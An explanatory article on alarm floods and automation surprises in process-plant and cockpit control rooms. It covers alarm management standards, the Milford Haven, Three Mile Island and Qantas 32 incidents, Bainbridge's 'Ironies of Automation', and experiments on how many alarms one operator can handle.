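# Alarm floods and automation surprise: why control room operators lose track of machine state, and what this means for AI assistants

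## What are alarm floods and automation surprises?

Alarm floods and automation surprises are two ways that operators, the people who supervise automated systems from a control room or cockpit, lose track of what those systems are doing. In an alarm flood, alarms reach an operator faster than the operator can deal with them. In an automation surprise, the automation does something the operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator was counting on. Most research on alarm floods comes from refineries, chemical plants and power stations, while most research on automation surprises comes from aircraft cockpits. Either can happen wherever a person oversees a largely automatic process through screens.

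### The control room

Automatic controllers run a modern process plant most of the time. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures, flows and levels. The controllers compare each measurement with a target value, called the setpoint, and open or close a valve to bring the measurement closer to it. In a large plant, the controllers sit near the equipment, and a network links them to one another and to the control room. This arrangement is called a distributed control system. The operator monitors the plant on screens that usually show schematic drawings with live values, graphs of recent trends, and a list of alarms with the time, source and priority of each. The screens and controls make up the operator's console, and each console covers the part of the plant that one operator runs.

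A layer of automatic protection sits above the controllers. A trip shuts equipment down when a measurement passes a safe limit, and an interlock blocks an action that could start a hazard. The operator handles the situations between routine control and emergency shutdown. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), a study of AI agents in a simulated chemical plant, gives typical cases: a pump fails and somebody must start the standby, or a heat exchanger deteriorates and somebody must cut the plant's throughput. The controllers do not choose these responses, and the protection system will stop the plant if nobody makes them in time. Even the small simulated plant has eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 protective functions.

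Safety engineers do not rely heavily on the operator. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), puts the typical chance that an operator will fail to take the correct action when called on at one in ten. Where the design, training and monitoring are exceptionally good, the chance is one in a hundred at best.

Roth's *Finishing the Interface Design* describes a field study of operators at two Canadian nuclear power plants, one with an old control room of hard-wired instruments and one with somewhat more computer technology. At both plants, operators looked for ways to suppress meaningless changes, make important readings stand out, and get information from the displays that the designers had not planned for. Roth concludes that monitoring a plant in normal operation is closer to problem-solving than to waiting for a signal.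 Operators also find faults without any alarm, either because they think of something worth checking or because they notice an odd reading while attending to something else.

But a plant has far more measurements than a person can watch this way. The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for a particle accelerator, gives this as the reason for alarm systems.

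### The life of an alarm

The International Society of Automation (ISA) publishes the main American standard on alarm management, ISA-18.2. As quoted in ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022), the standard defines an alarm as a sound or visible signal that alerts the operator to faulty equipment, a process that has strayed from its intended course, or another abnormal state "requiring a timely response". The need for a timely response is the most important part of this definition.

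*Alarm initiated activities* (Stanton, 1994) describes one alarm from the operator's point of view. An operator is filling a tank from a storage vessel, through a pipe with a valve and a pump, while busy setting up equipment further along. The pump starts to overheat. Suppose engineers have set its alarm limit at 80 °C.

When the pump's temperature crosses 80 °C, the alarm becomes active and the system annunciates it by sounding a horn and flashing a new line on the alarm list. The operator acknowledges the alarm by pressing a button or touching the screen, which stops the horn and turns the flashing line steady. Acknowledgement records that somebody has noticed the alarm, but it does not stop the pump from getting hotter.

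The operator next has to diagnose the problem from an alarm message that gives only a symptom. Stanton lists four plausible causes, each needing its own check: a fault in the pump itself, an empty storage vessel, a blocked or leaking supply pipe, and a closed valve. The operator might stop the pump at once, which protects it but also stops the filling. Or the operator might look for the cause, find that nobody opened the valve before starting the pump, and open it. The operator then has to recheck the reading from time to time to see whether the action worked. The alarm clears when the temperature has fallen, usually to a little below the limit. With a margin of two degrees, which engineers call a deadband, it would clear at 78 °C. Some alarms stay on until somebody resets them, for instance where equipment needs a physical inspection first.

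Real operators take shortcuts through this sequence. The control desk engineers Stanton describes quickly judge whether to ignore an alarm, monitor it, deal with it superficially or investigate it. Sometimes they try to correct and cancel an alarm they suspect is serious, to see what happens. They look for the cause only when that fails, and this search is the slow, mentally demanding part of the job.

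Operators have limited time to respond to an alarm. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), the international standard, sets out a timeline with an allowable response time and a consequence threshold. OPC Foundation's *Alarms*, an industry software specification, gives examples of what can happen beyond such a threshold, such as a spoiled product, an overflowing tank or a fire. Engineers therefore have to set the alarm limit early enough for a person to notice, think and act before the process reaches the threshold. If they set it too early, the alarm will sound during normal operation.

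### Alarms, status messages and nuisance alarms

An alarm is a signal that calls for a response, but much of what appears on alarm lists requires none. According to *Alarm management*, by a former HSE inspector on the website Human Factors 101, a signal should not be an alarm if nobody can define what the operator should do about it. Slides by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE, 2021) give "pump stopped" and "valve closed" as examples of normal events that plants should keep off the alarm list. These are status messages, but whether an event should trigger an alarm depends on context. An operator who has just switched off a pump doesn't need to be told that it stopped, while a pump that stops by itself may need attention within minutes.

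Status messages are still useful. *Advanced Control Room Alarm System* (2005), a set of requirements for nuclear plants from EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, recommends a separate display for them that operators can read when they have time. HSE suggests a log for events that concern only engineers.

An alarm is standing for as long as its condition persists, and it is stale if it has stood for a long time, such as 24 hours. A list full of stale alarms makes a new one harder to spot. The alarm rate, the usual measure of an operator's alarm load, counts only new alarms per operator in a fixed period, usually ten minutes, so a console can have a low alarm rate while its screen is cluttered with stale alarms.

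Engineers give each alarm a priority in advance so that an operator facing several knows where to start. This works only if high priorities are rare. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) suggests that about 80 per cent of the alarms that sound should be low priority, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high. If most alarms have the top priority, as they did at the Milford Haven refinery before its explosion in 1994, the ranking barely helps an operator choose between them. Plants assign priorities in a review called alarm rationalisation, in which a team decides whether each configured alarm is needed, what its limit should be and how the operator should respond.

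Nuisance alarms are false or need no action. The best-known is the chattering alarm, which switches on and off repeatedly in a short time. If the pump in Stanton's example ran at almost exactly 80 °C, small fluctuations in the reading could set off the alarm repeatedly. The deadband prevents much of this, as does a short delay before the alarm sounds. A fleeting alarm also comes and goes quickly but does not keep repeating. Operators can shelve a troublesome alarm, which hides it temporarily, but it then won't warn them if a real fault develops, so HSE asks for controls that bring it back when it matters again.

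### What counts as a flood

The IChemE Safety Centre, drawing on ISA-18.2 and a British industry guide, defines an alarm flood as a condition in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can effectively manage. Because that rate varies with the operator and the alarms, plants use fixed thresholds instead. By convention, a flood begins when more than ten new alarms reach one operator in ten minutes and ends when the count falls below five in ten minutes.

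The gap between the starting threshold of ten and the ending threshold of five makes floods last longer. If a console receives 3, 14, 22, 9, 6 and 4 new alarms in six successive ten-minute intervals, the flood starts in the interval with 14 and ends in the interval with 4. It continues through the intervals with 9 and 6, although neither would have started a flood. Two of the six intervals exceeded ten alarms, but the operator spent four of them in a flood. Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips*, a one-page reference from a trade magazine, lists both figures as useful measures, though they can give different impressions of the same hour. The lower ending threshold makes sense for an operator who is still working through a backlog when the rate first drops below ten.

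Counting alarms by fixed intervals can miss a flood. If eight alarms arrive in the last two minutes of one interval and eight more in the first two minutes of the next, the operator gets sixteen alarms in four minutes, yet the count records no flood. The count also doesn't reflect how difficult the alarms are to handle. According to Chemical Engineering, an operator can possibly respond to ten alarms in ten minutes for a short while, provided the alarms are simple. Ten alarms that each need the kind of diagnosis the overheating pump needed would be harder to handle in that time.

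One fault can set off several alarms. When a pump shuts down unexpectedly, the operator may get an alarm for the pump, another for low flow at its outlet and a third for low discharge pressure. All three are true, but the last two add little to the first. An alarm flood can therefore occur without any false alarms.

### Modes and automation surprises

A mode is a state of the automation that determines how it behaves and what a given input does. For example, someone who doesn't realize Caps Lock is on can press the right keys for a password and still have it rejected, because every letter is entered as a capital. The password field shows only dots, so they can't see the mistake on the screen. Psychologists call this a mode error, which is an action that would be right in the mode the person has in mind but is wrong in the mode the machine is in.

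Plant controllers also have modes. When a level controller is in automatic, the operator enters a desired level and the controller moves the valve to hold it. In manual, the operator sets the valve directly. An operator who thinks the controller is in automatic when it is in manual will expect it to correct a falling level, and it will not. This is an automation surprise, even though everything is working as designed.

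Automation can also surprise people who aren't confused about modes. Bainbridge (1983) points out in *Ironies of Automation* that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it. Suppose a tank develops a slow leak. The level controller opens the inlet valve further and further, so the level on the screen stays flat. Once the valve is fully open, the controller can no longer compensate, and the level drops. An operator who was watching only the level would think the problem had just begun, when it had been growing for hours.

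Alarm floods and automation surprises both reduce situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. In a flood, more information arrives than a person can take in. In an automation surprise, the operator gets too little information about what the automation is doing, or gets it in a form that is easy to miss. In both cases, the operator ends up acting on a wrong understanding of the plant.

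They can also occur together. Once the leaking tank's level falls, the operator may get a low-level alarm, then alarms from the pump that draws on the tank and from the equipment the pump feeds. By then, the operator is already mistaken about the previous few hours. A controller can also change mode during a flood, when the message about the change is one more line on a crowded list. Reducing the number of alarms would help with the second case but would do little for the first, because the operator's mistake began when there were no alarms.

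### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London, and her five-page paper remains a standard starting point for this subject. Her central argument is that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate as much as possible and leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate, which can be an "arbitrary collection of tasks". Broadly, the operator must monitor the automation and take over when it fails, and automation makes both tasks harder.

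Operators need skill to take over from automation, and that skill fades without use. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while novices overshoot and make it swing around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a novice again. Knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people acquire by trying things and seeing the results, also fades without use. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, whom later generations could not replace. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need better than average skill.

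It also requires an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called on in a sudden emergency doesn't have that time and must make the first decisions on very little information.

She based her argument about monitoring on laboratory studies of vigilance, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Plants must therefore leave the watching to an alarm system, but then it is unclear who will notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators write readings in a log does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that if a computer has the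 job because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies and from experience of industry, and some of its claims have more support than others. Experiments by Wickens and Kessel, which Stanton reviews, partly support the point about the operator's picture. People who controlled a system by hand kept updating their understanding of it, an opportunity that people who only monitored it did not have. But the monitors had only one task while the others had two, and which group detected faults better would depend largely on the workload. The half-hour limit is harder to apply outside the laboratory. The nuclear operators Roth describes gave themselves things to look for instead of waiting for a rare signal,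 which may be how people cope with a job that Bainbridge considered impossible as designed.

Bainbridge's remedies were mostly about practice. She wanted operators to have some hands-on control in every shift or, where that was impossible, time on a simulator. Nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to teach general strategies. She observed that operators who deal with frequent alarms throughout the day get plenty of practice in thinking about the process, while operators on a plant where they rarely have to intervene get hardly any. She therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest spending on training.

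## How does one fault turn into hundreds of alarms?

Most alarm floods begin with a single disturbance that spreads through connected equipment and pushes one measurement after another past its alarm limit. The standard example is the explosion at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, in west Wales, on 24 July 1994. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) investigated, and its 1997 report covers the alarms as well as the equipment.

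### Milford Haven, 1994

A severe electrical storm disturbed several of the refinery's units that morning, and lightning started a fire that put the crude distillation unit out of action. Staff shut down the units that depended on it, except the fluid catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. The explosion came about five hours later. HSE's investigation summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, traces it to a vessel that filled with liquid because its outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open.

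The vessel was the debutaniser, a column that separates butane and lighter gases from petrol. Pumps kept sending liquid into it. Once the column was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system into the flare line, the pipework that takes unwanted gas to be burned at a stack. The flare knock-out drum on that line catches stray liquid before the gas reaches the flame. The drum overfilled too, and liquid carried over into its outlet pipe, which was designed only for gas and weakened by internal corrosion. The pipe broke at an elbow and released about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour, which ignited 110 metres away.

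*Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture* (Marsh, 2020), a one-page summary for engineers, reports 26 injuries and a cost of $154 million. Nobody died, because very few people were on site that Sunday afternoon. The refinery was shut for nine weeks and took another nine to return to full capacity.

Comparing the liquid flowing into the debutaniser with the liquid flowing out would have shown operators that the valve was stuck. But HSE found that the control room graphics gave them no overview of the process for making this comparison. They had to work from separate screens, each showing part of the unit, while alarms kept arriving.

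The most important of those alarms, the flare drum's level alarm, went off at 12.56, about 25 minutes before the explosion. The investigators could not establish that anybody saw it.

The control system had 1,365 monitoring points and about 2,040 configured alarms. In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, 275 alarms reached the two operators, one every 2.3 seconds. Shared equally, that is about 128 per operator in ten minutes, nearly thirteen times the usual threshold for an alarm flood. Even at thirty seconds each, the 275 alarms would have taken about 137 minutes to deal with, and the operators had 21 minutes between them.

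The true total was probably higher, because the count comes from one surviving journal, the control system's running record of alarms. The count also covers only the last 10.7 minutes. The flare drum alarm came at 12.56, roughly a quarter of an hour before that period began, so the figure of 275 doesn't measure how busy the operators were at that moment. By then, though, they had been handling a disturbed plant for hours.

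The alarm priorities were little help to the operators. *Managing alarms to eliminate overload*, an article in the trade magazine Process Engineering, reports that the system had five settings: emergency, high, low, "journal" (recorded but not displayed) and no action. Engineers had set 87 per cent of the alarms to high. If the alarms in the final minutes followed the same proportions, about 239 of the 275 were high priority. An operator who ignored all the others would still have received one every 2.7 seconds.

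HSE and Marsh both list other causes. Poor maintenance had left the refinery with a defective valve and a corroded pipe. To cut hydrocarbon losses and reprocessing costs, the refinery had also replaced the automatic system that pumped liquid quickly from the flare drum to a waste tank. The new system was slower and returned the liquid to the cracking unit, and nobody assessed how the change might affect the plant in an upset. Staff also kept trying to run the cracking unit when, in HSE's judgement, they should have shut it down.

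Fewer alarms would have given the operators a better chance of finding the stuck valve or noticing the drum. If the valve had worked, or the old pumps had still been in place, the same flood of alarms might have done no harm.

### How a disturbance multiplies

Each piece of equipment in a process plant depends on others for its feed, heating, cooling or power. When one fails, the flow, temperature or composition of the material leaving it changes, and that change passes to the next piece of equipment. Many plants also send part of their output back to an earlier stage, so a disturbance can travel upstream too.

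Automatic controllers can mask the disturbance for a while, as with the leaking tank. If several have been compensating for the same disturbance, their valves may reach the end of their travel at about the same time, and a quiet alarm list then fills quickly.

Protective trips add more alarms. A trip that stops a compressor protects it, but the upstream vessel then has nowhere to send its gas, and the downstream vessel gets none. Pressure rises upstream and falls downstream, which may set off alarms in both vessels and perhaps further trips.

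A single measurement can also set off more than one alarm. The level in a tank may have a high alarm, a "high-high" alarm a little above it, and a matching pair for low levels. Engineers can add others for a reading that changes too fast, strays too far from its setpoint or comes from a faulty sensor. Milford Haven averaged about one and a half alarms per monitoring point. A small disturbance may set off only the first alarm on a measurement, but a large one affects more measurements and pushes readings past several limits in succession, so the operator gets more alarms for each measurement.

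Engineers usually choose alarm limits for normal running, and the limits can be meaningless at other times. A low-flow alarm is useful while a pump should be running, but during a shutdown it will sound for every pump operators stop on purpose. During start-up, equipment that is still warming up will set off low-temperature alarms. The readings are correct, but the alarms call for no action, and they arrive while the operators are busy with an unusual task. Engineers can link alarms to the state of the plant, but that takes more work than setting one fixed limit.

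Chattering then increases the number of alarms further. Few measurements sit close to an alarm limit in steady operation, but in an upset many drift towards their limits and some hover there. Suppose a disturbance pushes 60 measurements out of range and each sets off two alarms, making 120. If twelve of those alarms chatter and sound ten times each, the operator receives 228 alarms, all of which may come from one failed pump.

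The last cause is that alarms are easier to add than to remove. On an old control panel, each alarm needed its own wiring and its own small window that lit up. In a distributed control system, an engineer can add one just by typing in a limit. An alarm is also an easy answer when someone in a safety review asks how the operator would know that something had gone wrong. To remove one, somebody has to take responsibility for deciding that nobody needs it.

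Engineers can justify each of these alarms individually and still produce a system that operators can't use during an upset. They usually work out the allowed response time for each alarm separately. Five minutes may be plenty for one alarm, but if thirty alarms with five-minute limits arrive together, the operator has ten seconds for each.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

An alarm flood can happen without much software. The control room at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, had little modern information technology when part of the second reactor's core melted on 28 March 1979. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island described a huge panel with hundreds of alarms, and some key indicators in places where the operators could not see them.

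The accident began 36 seconds after 4 a.m., when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators tripped. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor's cooling water, so the failure affected the whole plant within seconds. The turbine shut down after two seconds. The cooling water heated up and expanded, a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, and the reactor shut down at eight seconds. All of this happened automatically, as designed.

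More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. Two operators were in the control room, with a shift supervisor in an office behind them and a foreman elsewhere in the plant. Even spread over ten minutes and split between the two operators, 100 alarms would be five times the flood threshold. The operators could not suppress the unimportant alarms. One of them, Craig Faust, later told the Commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel."

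The relief valve should have closed again after 13 seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the panel showed that the electric power that opened the valve was off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. As at Milford Haven, they relied on a wrong indication of a valve's position, and a long list of alarms did not help them notice the error.

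The most confusing readings came from the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor that keeps the cooling water under pressure. Water in the reactor was turning to steam and pushing the remaining water up into the tank, so the tank's water level rose while the pressure fell. The operators had learned in training never to let the tank fill completely, and they took the rising level as proof that the reactor had plenty of water. When two emergency pumps started automatically and sent in about 1,000 gallons a minute, the operators shut one down and cut the other to less than 100. The panel showed temperature and pressure, but no instrument combined the two to warn that the water was boiling.

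Some alarms and readings did point to the leak. At 4.11, an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the reactor building, where the escaping water was collecting. The temperature of the drain pipe below the relief valve reached 285 °F, well above the 200 °F that one emergency procedure gave as a sign of an open valve. But the pipe already ran hot in normal operation because of a slight leak, and the crew discounted the reading. Somebody closed a backup valve at 6.22. By 6.48, as much as two-thirds of the core may have been out of the water.

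The 100 alarms came in the first few minutes, but the wrong diagnosis lasted more than two hours, so the flood cannot be the whole explanation. Other investigations had blamed operator error. The Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it looked into why they had not. It found that their training was greatly deficient and that the written procedures could be read as telling them to do what they did. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, after a similar accident, an engineer at the reactor's supplier had written a memo urging the company to warn operators against turning off the emergency cooling, but no new instructions followed.

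The control room had problems long before the accident. A shift supervisor testified to the President's Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit. During the accident, valves on the emergency water supply to the steam generators were closed, and a maintenance tag covered one of the lights that would have shown this. Nobody noticed for eight minutes. The delay didn't significantly affect the outcome, but it gave the operators a second problem to work out while they were trying to understand the first. The Commission also found that the firm that designed the plant had never systematically evaluated how the control room would perform in a serious accident.

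### Qantas flight 32, 2010

The crew of Qantas flight 32 also faced a sudden mass of messages from a single failure, and landed safely. The aircraft, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board, left Singapore for Sydney on 4 November 2010. About four minutes after take-off, a turbine disc burst in one of its four engines, and fragments tore through the left wing and the underside of the fuselage.

*In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), the final report by Australia's transport accident investigators, the ATSB, attributes most of the system failures to debris hitting the systems' wiring. The debris struck two main bundles, one in the wing and one in the belly, and damaged about 650 wires. Some of the wires in the belly were backups for those in the wing. The crew partly or completely lost the hydraulics, electrical supply, flight controls, brakes, fuel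 system and engine fire protection. The disturbance spread through wiring that separate systems shared, whereas in a refinery a disturbance spreads mostly through the material being processed.

The cockpit display first showed an overheat warning for the damaged engine, and many more messages followed within seconds. Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight’s QF32 crew’s “professional” response* cites reports of more than 50 warnings.

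The A380's monitoring system ranks messages by seriousness and displays the most serious first, with a checklist of what to do. The pilots complete that checklist and go on to the next, unless something more serious comes up. The system also divides a flight into twelve phases and holds back messages that would be a distraction in the current one. This allowed the crew to deal with the failures one at a time, even though they had occurred almost at once. The initial procedures took about 50 minutes. If the press figure is right, the crew worked through about one message a minute, which is roughly the rate at which a plant would begin to count an alarm flood.

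The pilots still had to interpret the ranked messages. Some reported faults in a hydraulic system powered by the two engines on the undamaged side, and the pilots began to wonder whether the monitoring system itself had failed. They checked the engine and hydraulic displays, discussed what they saw, and decided that a monitoring malfunction was unlikely. Airbus later confirmed that every message corresponded to a real condition. The crew took particular care over the fuel system, whose display was on screen for eight minutes in one reconstructed stretch of the flight. They decided against transferring any more fuel between tanks because they could not be sure that the system was intact. Some fuel procedures they had already completed reappeared after a reset of the fuel measurement system.

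Cabin crew who had seen the damage to the wing also tried to call the captain and got no response. The airline sent a message about the failures it could see from the ground, but the pilots only had time to acknowledge it.

The A380's cockpit is designed for two pilots, but this flight had five, because it carried a relief pilot and two extra captains for a check flight. Together they had more than 72,000 flying hours. The captain flew, the first officer worked through the messages, and the others made announcements and helped assess the damage. They also calculated the landing distance. The first attempt gave no result, and the second showed that the aircraft could stop with 100 metres of runway to spare.

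The ATSB nevertheless thought that the captain and first officer would probably have responded in much the same way on their own, although they might have taken longer or dropped less essential tasks. Staffing levels alone do not explain the different outcome at Three Mile Island either. Four men handled the early stages there, and more senior staff began arriving within 45 minutes, but they shared a misunderstanding of what the reactor was doing.

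The state of the controls made a bigger difference. The aircraft remained controllable, the autopilot still worked, and there was ample fuel despite the leak. The crew considered returning to Singapore immediately but chose to circle near the airport. They told air traffic control they would need about 30 minutes, and were able to take longer when the procedures required it. They kept checking the fuel and reviewing the decision, and tested the aircraft's handling before they began the approach. They landed about an hour and three quarters after the engine failed.

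The operators at Milford Haven could not pause their plant while liquid was still flowing into the flare system. The closest they could have come was to shut down the cracking unit, which would have cut off the source of the liquid. At Three Mile Island the reactor shut down within eight seconds, but its fuel kept producing heat, so the operators had to keep it covered with water while they tried to work out what had gone wrong.

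## How many alarms can one operator handle?

An operator can keep up with alarms as long as the average time needed to deal with one is shorter than the average gap between them. Nobody could have kept up at Milford Haven, where an alarm came every 2.3 seconds. At one alarm a minute, or one every thirty seconds, whether an operator can keep up depends on the alarms, the operator and the screen. Researchers have timed operators in simulators and raised the alarm rate until performance fell. Their estimates of one person's limit range from about ten to about thirty alarms in ten minutes.

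### Utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the available time that an operator's tasks take up. For alarms alone, the formula is:

utilisation = number of alarms × handling time ÷ length of the period

Handling time is the time the operator spends working on an alarm, not counting any time the alarm waits on the list while the operator is busy with another. When utilisation is above 100 per cent, work arrives faster than the operator can do it, and a backlog grows for as long as that rate lasts.

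Reising, Downs and Bayn (2004) estimated the handling time from video recordings of operators responding to plant upsets in high-fidelity simulator training. They divided the responses into separate behaviours, recorded how often each one occurred and how long it took, and combined these figures into an average of about 49 seconds per alarm. As a hypothetical example, if operators opened a trend graph for half of the alarms and studied it for 20 seconds each time, the graphs would contribute 10 of the 49 seconds. Reising and Montgomery (2005) explain the method in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*.

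With ten alarms in ten minutes, the operator needs 490 of the 600 seconds, so utilisation is 82 per cent. With twenty alarms, the operator needs 980 seconds, and utilisation is 163 per cent. The operator can handle about twelve in the ten minutes, which leaves about eight. If the alarms then stopped, the operator would need a little over six minutes to clear the backlog. If they kept arriving at that rate for a full hour, about 46 would be waiting at the end.

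Reising and Montgomery also cite research on mental workload that advises against filling more than 80 per cent of a person's time. At that limit, an operator needs about 61 seconds to do 49 seconds of work, so Reising and Montgomery allow roughly one minute per alarm during a burst. This matches the usual threshold for a flood, ten alarms in ten minutes.

Uneven arrivals are another reason to stay well below 100 per cent. Suppose alarms arrive at random and each takes exactly 49 seconds. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average wait over a long period as:

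average wait = utilisation × handling time ÷ (2 × (1 − utilisation))

At ten alarms in ten minutes, an alarm waits just under two minutes on average for the operator's attention. At 11.6 alarms, the operator is busy 95 per cent of the time and the average wait quadruples to nearly eight minutes. A ten-minute flood would end before the average wait reached that level, but alarms from a single fault arrive in tighter clusters than random ones, which lengthens waits. An alarm that needs a response within five minutes could therefore run out of time in the queue even though the operator can, on average, handle alarms faster than they arrive.

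### The Louisiana State University experiments

The 49-second figure came from watching operators at whatever alarm rate the training scenario produced. The Center for Operator Performance, an industry consortium, commissioned Louisiana State University to raise the alarm rate and see when performance fell.

Uhack (2010), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room*, ran the first experiment with 39 volunteers on a pipeline simulator. The volunteers were engineering and construction management students, according to *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* in Chemical Processing, by David Strobhar, an engineer closely involved in the consortium, and Craig Harvey, who supervised Uhack's thesis. Each student ran ten scenarios, two at each rate of one, two, five, ten and twenty alarms in ten minutes. At each rate, one scenario listed the alarms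 in order of time and the other grouped them by priority. The experiment measured how long students took to acknowledge an alarm and to start corrective action, and whether their response was accurate, according to Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010).

The students performed almost identically at one, two, five and ten alarms, but much worse at twenty. Uhack found significant differences in all three measurements across the rates and displays. With twenty alarms, the students did about 40 per cent better using the grouped list than the chronological one. They also maintained their response times to urgent alarms by neglecting low-priority ones.

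*Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (Harvey, Uhack and Bégat, 2015), the journal version of this work, recommends no more than one alarm per minute. That is a cautious reading of the results, because the students faced no rate between ten and twenty alarms per ten minutes, so their limit could have been eleven or nineteen. The utilisation formula narrows the limit only a little. If students kept up at ten alarms and fell behind at twenty, their average handling time was probably between 30 and 60 seconds, which includes the 49 seconds from the training videos.

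The second experiment used 25 working pipeline and refinery operators instead of students and lengthened the runs to an hour. In *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, Buddaraju (2011) gave them problems such as pressure losses and differences between the amounts of liquid flowing in and out, with alarms arriving at rates of 15, 20, 25 and 30 per ten minutes. A conference paper with the same title (Buddaraju, Harvey and Knapp, 2011) describes six one-hour scenarios, which would total 810 alarms for an operator who completed them all.

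The operators averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest. Buddaraju found a statistically significant difference in response time between 25 and 30 alarms, and at 30 the alarms began to queue. The operators, too, put the high- and medium-priority alarms first and spent less time on the rest.

The lowest alarm rate was tested only with the chronological list and the highest only with the grouped list, so the rise in response time from 19 to 26 seconds could reflect the change in display as well as the change in rate. Average response times were slightly shorter with the grouped list, so the change in display is more likely to have hidden some of the slowdown than to have caused it.

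Grouping helped the professionals less than the students. The professionals' improvement was not statistically significant, although 80 per cent of them preferred the grouped list. Experience may explain the difference, but so may the mix of alarms. A third of the students' alarms were high priority, so at 20 alarms they had six or seven urgent ones to pick out. Only 5 per cent of the professionals' alarms were high priority, in line with industry guides, so even at 30 alarms they had one or two urgent ones, too few for a grouped list to help much.

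*Effect of different alarm interfaces on controller response* (Datta, 2014) describes a later experiment at the same university that compared three displays at ten and twenty alarms. It used separate groups of people, 31 in all. Speed and accuracy differed significantly between the displays. A revised version of the grouped list had the best average acknowledgement time, response time and accuracy.

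### Handling time and waiting time

The utilisation formula can use the operators' 19 to 26 seconds only if those figures measure time spent handling each alarm. Buddaraju measured response time, which researchers often count from when the alarm appears, and that would include any wait before the operator starts on it. Chemical Processing gives the figures as seconds "per alarm" without specifying whether they are handling times or response times.

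At 15 alarms in ten minutes, an alarm arrives every 40 seconds on average. An operator who takes 19 seconds per alarm has time to spare, so few alarms wait, and the handling time must be close to 19 seconds. Utilisation is then about 48 per cent.

At 30 alarms every ten minutes, one arrives every 20 seconds. If each took 26 seconds of work, utilisation would be 130 per cent and the operator would fall behind by about seven alarms every ten minutes. After an hour, the operator would be answering alarms that were nearly 14 minutes old, and the average time from alarm to response would be about seven minutes. An average of 26 seconds from alarm to response is possible only if handling took about 20 seconds or less, which would put utilisation close to 100 per cent, consistent with the queue that was starting to form.

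The 26 seconds could still be all handling time if the operators skipped many alarms and the average left those out. Strobhar and Harvey attribute the queue to operators taking longer to assess new alarms, which suggests that the work slowed down. The figures therefore support a handling time of 19 to 26 seconds and a utilisation of 95 to 130 per cent at the highest alarm rate.

When the professionals repeated part of the students' experiment, they performed about the same as the students at ten alarms but were about twice as fast at twenty. Strobhar and Harvey conclude that experience makes a difference only under pressure. But a queue can turn a small difference in speed into a large difference in response time, so the result does not show that an experienced operator can handle twice as many alarms. Suppose an alarm arrives every 30 seconds. A professional who needs 29 seconds for each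 alarm finishes before the next one arrives, so the average response takes 29 seconds. A student who needs 33 seconds falls three seconds further behind with every alarm. Over twenty alarms, the student's average response takes about 62 seconds, more than twice the professional's.

### Why the estimates differ

The handling time from the training videos was about twice as long as the Louisiana operators' times. Waiting cannot explain the difference, because if the Louisiana figures include waiting, the true handling times were even shorter.

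The tasks were different. The operators in the videos were handling simulated plant upsets and had to work out how the alarms were related. The Louisiana operators ran a pipeline simulation repeatedly, so they had a chance to learn which response each alarm needed.

Strobhar and Harvey also gave the participants no monitoring, routine control, paperwork or communication to do, so that they could find the upper limit for alarms alone. They argue that a target alarm rate means little unless it specifies how much other work the operator has. In a real upset, an operator may be on the phone to somebody in the plant while the alarms arrive.

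The measurements probably also differed in what they counted as a response. The Louisiana students' response time ended when they started corrective action, whereas a method that adds up all of an operator's alarm-related behaviour can include later checks on whether the action worked.

People can sort alarms much faster than they can deal with them. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues asked 45 people to classify messages on a scrolling list as one of four target alarms or as something else. A message appeared every one, four or eight seconds, and targets made up 2, 6 or 10 per cent of the messages. In spare moments, they also judged whether pairs of rotated figures matched. Participants detected targets less accurately when messages appeared every second than at the slower rates, but they did no better at eight seconds than at four. The share of targets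 did not significantly affect accuracy.

A message every four seconds is 150 in ten minutes, five times the highest rate in the Louisiana experiments. The participants only had to recognise a message and click a button, so the result doesn't measure how well they diagnose faults. But it suggests that reading an alarm takes only a few of the 49 seconds. The finding about the share of targets is weaker, because each combination of speed and share had only five participants.

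Better screens can shorten the time an operator spends on each alarm. Buddaraju cites a 2005 study in which a redesigned interface cut the time operators took to deal with events such as leaks and power failures by 41 per cent. A cut of that size would bring 49 seconds per alarm down to 29, so an operator at the 80 per cent ceiling could handle 16 or 17 alarms in ten minutes instead of about ten.

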